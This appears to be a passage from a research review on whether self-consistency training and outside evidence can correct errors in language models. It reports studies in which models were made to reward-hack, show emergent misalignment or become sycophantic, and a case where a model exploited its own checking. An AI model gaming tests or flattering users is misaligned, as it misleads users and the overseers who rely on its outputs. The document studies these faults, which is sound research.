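The researchers would then ask kinds of questions not used in training, such as which country a city is in, what its latitude is, or whether a nearby point is land or water. They could also check whether the model uses the same internal record to answer different kinds of questions. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) did this for facts in biographies by training a probe on one format and applying it to another, where it worked about equally well. If a probe trained on distance questions failed on direction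 questions, the model would probably be using a separate record for each.

Two comparison models would help identify the cause of any change. One would train on its own answers without a reward for agreement, and the other would train on the true distances and directions. If the coordinates improved only in the model trained on true answers, then training can refine the map, but rewarding agreement didn't. If the coordinates didn't improve even in that model, the training might be adding separate records, as in Park's experiment.

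A search found no study that ran this experiment. Wolfram and Schein compared GPT-4o's mistakes across different kinds of prompt, but did not train the model.

Even if the experiment succeeded, self-consistency training would not correct shared errors, such as placing every Austrian city 50 km too far east. Researchers would therefore have to measure separately whether the cities' positions relative to one another became more accurate and whether the whole group moved closer to its true position.

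## What can correct errors on which the model already agrees with itself?

An error that a model repeats however the question is worded produces no contradiction, so training for agreement tends to preserve it or make it worse. Correcting it takes information from outside the model, such as a trusted text, a program that checks the answer, or a second model that makes different mistakes. Exact checkers exist for mathematics, but most facts about the world can be checked only against records and measurements. In a consistent model, a few outside facts could in principle correct many related answers, although there is little evidence on how far corrections spread.

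### Faults that survive training for agreement

The most direct evidence comes from Africa and Mani's experiments with seven kinds of consistency training, though it concerns behaviour rather than facts. They used 108 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each of which had one of four faults.

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, such as by writing a program that only outputs the answers a test checks for. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as reckless financial advice. A model that has learned a spurious correlation relies on an accidental cue. In this case, the word "ambiance" in restaurant reviews was associated with certain ratings in training but not in the test.

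The researchers trained models to be sycophantic, using conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. They then tested whether the model would also confirm wrong answers, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (it is 6). This table shows the share of training runs in which each fault became less common.

| Fault | All seven methods | Activation training | Output training |
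|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% | 95% |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% | 95% |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% | 35% |

In the other five methods, the model wrote its own training answers, for example by keeping the most confident of three attempts or by revising a first draft. These methods reduced sycophancy in only 12–42% of runs. Judging by the number of runs, they reduced reward hacking only about half the time, less often than the 63% figure would suggest.

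Suppose a method samples several answers, scores them and trains the model on the one with the highest score. Africa and Mani prove that a fault becomes more common in the training data if faulty answers tend to score higher, and less common if they tend to score lower. For example, if 30% of a model's answers are sycophantic and these always score higher than the rest, the highest-scoring of three answers will be sycophantic 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66% of the time. If they always score lower, it will be sycophantic 0.3³ ≈ 3% of the time.

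This condition explained little of the results. In most cases, the share of faulty answers differed by less than 10 percentage points between low and high scores. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned four models on one self-written answer per prompt, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, so much of the improvement seems to come from training on self-written answers in general. The control left sycophancy almost unchanged. Keeping the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points on average, and revising a draft raised it by 7.8.

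Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grew because it is a stable habit. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

The researchers created these faults on purpose, and naturally occurring ones may respond differently. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points on average in pretrained Llama models but hardly changed in versions already tuned as assistants. Irpan and colleagues had found that activation and output training reduced sycophancy. Their model usually answered well when the prompt contained no opinion, so training it to match those answers helped, whereas in Africa and Mani's experiments those answers often contained the fault already.

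### Wrong answers that never vary

A model can consistently repeat a common misconception. For example, many texts say that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A model that has learned this will probably give the same wrong answer however someone words the question. If it occasionally gives the correct answer, self-consistency training will make that answer rarer.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how common such errors are in nine older Qwen and Llama models, using trivia and science questions. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a greater share of their mistakes. Tan and colleagues suggest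 that misconceptions in the training text may be one cause, but they did not test this.

Sampling more answers doesn't help find self-consistent errors. A method based on disagreement between samples scored 0.82–0.92 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) at separating correct answers from errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36–0.54 when the errors were self-consistent. Probes of the model's activations scored 0.75–0.86 on the self-consistent errors, so the activations contain some sign that the answer is wrong. But training the probes required correct answers.

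High agreement can be a poor guide to correctness on difficult questions too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* reports a test in which GPT-4.1, also an old model, answered hard science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions among the four options. Shuffling the options can expose that preference, but not a false belief about the science.

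### Learning from outside text

He et al. distinguish rewards that are internal to the model from those that are external. Internal rewards come from the model's confidence or from agreement among its answers, and they reinforce the answers it already tends to give. External rewards come from existing text or from a computation that doesn't depend on the model's beliefs.

Accuracy at predicting real text is the easiest outside reward to scale. Some methods reward a model for correctly predicting the next token of a document, and others reward reasoning that improves the prediction. This can teach the model new facts, but where the text is wrong, it rewards the model for predicting the error.

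In the earlier example, 70% of texts date a battle to 1410 and 30% to 1411. A model that gives the two dates in those proportions matches the date in a randomly chosen text 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always answers 1410 matches it 70% of the time. Rewarding correct predictions of the text therefore pushes the model towards certainty about the more common date, whether or not that date is true.

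Developers can avoid some of these errors by choosing texts they trust, as Akyürek and colleagues did when they supplied facts and fixed them as true. Someone then has to judge which sources are reliable, and the training can correct only the misconceptions those sources bear on. Another method, from He and colleagues, turns questions and answers from the web, on subjects such as law and physics, into multiple-choice questions. A program can check the model's choice against the answer key without error, but the key comes from web pages and may be wrong.

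With retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents when a user asks a question and adds relevant passages to the prompt. This can provide recent or obscure facts, and models often combine facts in a prompt better than facts they have to recall. But retrieval doesn't change the weights, so the model may repeat its old mistake when it answers without the documents. The passages also need independent origins to confirm one another, because five pages that copied the same source provide no more evidence than that source alone.

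### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Finding a formula for an integral can be difficult, but a program can test a proposed formula by calculating its value at a few points. A program can also run code against a set of tests. He et al. argue that such checks make good rewards because their reliability doesn't change as the model improves.

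They tested a weaker version of this idea, in which the model checked its own work. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Two small Qwen models each wrote solutions, then used a separate prompt to judge whether their own solutions were correct, and that verdict served as the reward. Both became more accurate than when they were rewarded for confidence.

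The rewards became less accurate after about 200 steps, as the model began to exploit its own checking. They then recovered and stayed correct more than half the time, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. The checking depended on how well the model followed instructions. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from above 60% accuracy to over 80% and succeeded with either of two checking prompts, while the pretrained version succeeded with only one.

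He and colleagues treat this as an example of an outside reward, although the model itself was the judge. Self-judging works here because a Countdown puzzle contains everything needed to check a solution. A model that can't find the right combination of numbers can still calculate the result of a proposed one. Checking a recalled fact is usually no easier than recalling it. A model that believes the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will probably use the same belief to check the answer.

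Proof checkers are the strongest example of an outside check. In Lean, a language for writing proofs, a computer verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. Anthropic's model Claude had helped to find the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). That certification is much stronger evidence than any number of matching answers from Claude would have been.

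Very few facts about the world have a checker like this.

| Claim | How to check it | What the check relies on |
|---|---|---|
| A program prints 42 | Run the program | A working computer |
| Two given points are 97 km apart | Calculate the distance | The coordinates and the shape of the Earth |
| Innsbruck is at 47.27° north | Measure its position | Instruments and an agreed city centre |
| It will rain in Innsbruck tomorrow | Wait | A weather record |
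| A battle took place in 1410 | Consult documents from the time | Sources that may be lost or mistaken |

A program that checks whether a model's distance follows from its coordinates may approve a wrong distance if the coordinates are wrong. Calculation can extend what the model knows about places, but the positions have to come from measurements. Forecasts are unusual because anyone can score them once the event has happened, though this gives no feedback on facts about the past.

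### Learning from another model

Where no exact checker exists, a second model can serve as an outside source if it makes different mistakes. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models on mathematics problems without giving them the answers. They rewarded each model for matching the other model's majority answer instead of its own.

In the main experiment, the researchers paired Qwen models with Llama models and gave one model in each pair reworded problems. Average accuracy over seven tests of mathematics, programming and science rose by 3.0–7.9 percentage points. All four models also scored 0.8–3.4 points higher than when they were trained with their own majority vote as the reward.

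Yang and colleagues also worked out where this training leads on a single question with one right and one wrong answer. Let p_A and p_B be the probabilities that models A and B give the right answer. A model that trains on its own votes becomes certain of the right answer only if it starts above 50%. If the models instead learn from each other's votes at the same rate, both become certain of the right answer when

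p_A + p_B > 1,

and both become certain of the wrong one when the sum is below 1. The table applies this result to three cases.

| p_A | p_B | Each learns from its own votes | Each learns from the other's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 80% | 10% | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| 30% | 30% | Both wrong | Both wrong |

Yang and colleagues use the top row to show the benefit. Suppose A and B have these probabilities on half of the questions and swap them on the other half. Each model would be right on 50% of the questions after learning from its own votes, but on all of them after learning from the other's.

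But the same theorem also allows exchanging votes to lower accuracy. If the questions followed the middle row, where the more confident model is wrong, both models' accuracy would fall from 50% to zero. Exchanging votes therefore helps only if the more confident model tends to be right. It can't correct a misconception that both models hold, as in the bottom row.

The experiments support the idea that models need to make different errors to correct each other. After training, two copies of the same model gave the same majority answer about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for two models from different families, one of which was trained on reworded problems. Over 12 runs, the advantage over training on a model's own votes tended to be larger when the two models agreed less, with a correlation of 0.88.

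The gains may not extend to factual knowledge. On GPQA, a difficult science test that relies on factual knowledge more than the other six, the four models scored only 22–31% after training. Random guessing among the four options would give 25%.

How often models share factual errors depends on how researchers count them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions to which Qwen2.5-14B always gave the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions in Tan's comparison, including those Llama answered correctly, and the models answered in their own words. The 87% covers only models that were wrong and had to choose from a list.

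For 98.4% of the questions in the Colombian test, at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. A majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that more accurate models share more of their errors, so a second model may become less useful for correcting the first as both improve.

A second model can provide its activations as well as its answers. When Tan and colleagues added these activations to their probes, the scores for detecting self-consistent errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93. Training these probes again required correct answers. An outside judge can also prefer the faulty answers. In one experiment, Africa and Mani had a separate model score and select the training answers, and sycophancy still increased.

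### How far a few outside facts can spread

Advocates of consistency training, such as Pres and colleagues, propose using it alongside ordinary training, not instead of outside evidence. If each new fact changed every answer that depends on it, a small amount of outside evidence could correct many errors.

A few facts from outside the model could correct many errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose a model's map of a small region has the right shape but is too far east, slightly rotated and 10% too small. If every answer comes from this map, none of them conflict. Four numbers describe the error: two for the shift, one for the rotation and one for the scale. The true coordinates of two cities also provide four numbers, so they are enough to correct every city on the map.

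If the map's shape is only roughly right, moving the whole map to the correct position leaves some error. Suppose every city is 50 km too far east and also typically has an independent error of 10 km, so the typical total error is √(50² + 10²), or about 51 km. An outside source gives the true position of one city, and the model moves the whole map to fit. This removes the 50 km shift but adds the first city's independent error to those of the other cities. Their typical error becomes √(10² + 10²), or about 14 km. Fitting the map to four known cities would reduce it to about 11 km.

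The model could also restore consistency by rejecting the new fact. Suppose it gives a true outside claim a probability of 99%, but the claim contradicts three of its existing answers, each with a probability of 90%. The labelling step in Deductive Closure Training would compare these products:

- keep the old answers: 0.01 × 0.9³ = 0.0073
- accept the new claim: 0.99 × 0.1³ = 0.0010

The old answers outweigh the outside fact by a factor of about seven. The calculation treats them as three separate pieces of evidence, although they may all come from one mistake. Developers therefore have to treat the outside fact as certain, or at least give it much more weight than the model's own answers.

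In experiments, new facts have spread unevenly. Akyürek and colleagues found that training on implications worked much better with ten invented changes to the world than with 1,000. In Calanzone and colleagues' experiments, facts about broad categories spread well to narrower ones. Park's small model could use new cities more widely after learning about them through angles than through distances. How far a fact spreads seems to depend on how the model receives it and on which links the model already has.

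Testing the advocates' hope directly would require teaching the same new facts to two versions of a model, one with earlier consistency training and one without, and comparing how many related answers change. None of these experiments does this, and a search found no other study that did.

Stronger links between a model's answers would also spread false facts further. Pres and colleagues use the statement that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan to illustrate how a new fact should affect other answers. The statement is false, because four emperors, including Hirohito, have reigned since Meiji. A model that accepted it and made all its other beliefs consistent with it would have to deny that Hirohito was ever emperor.
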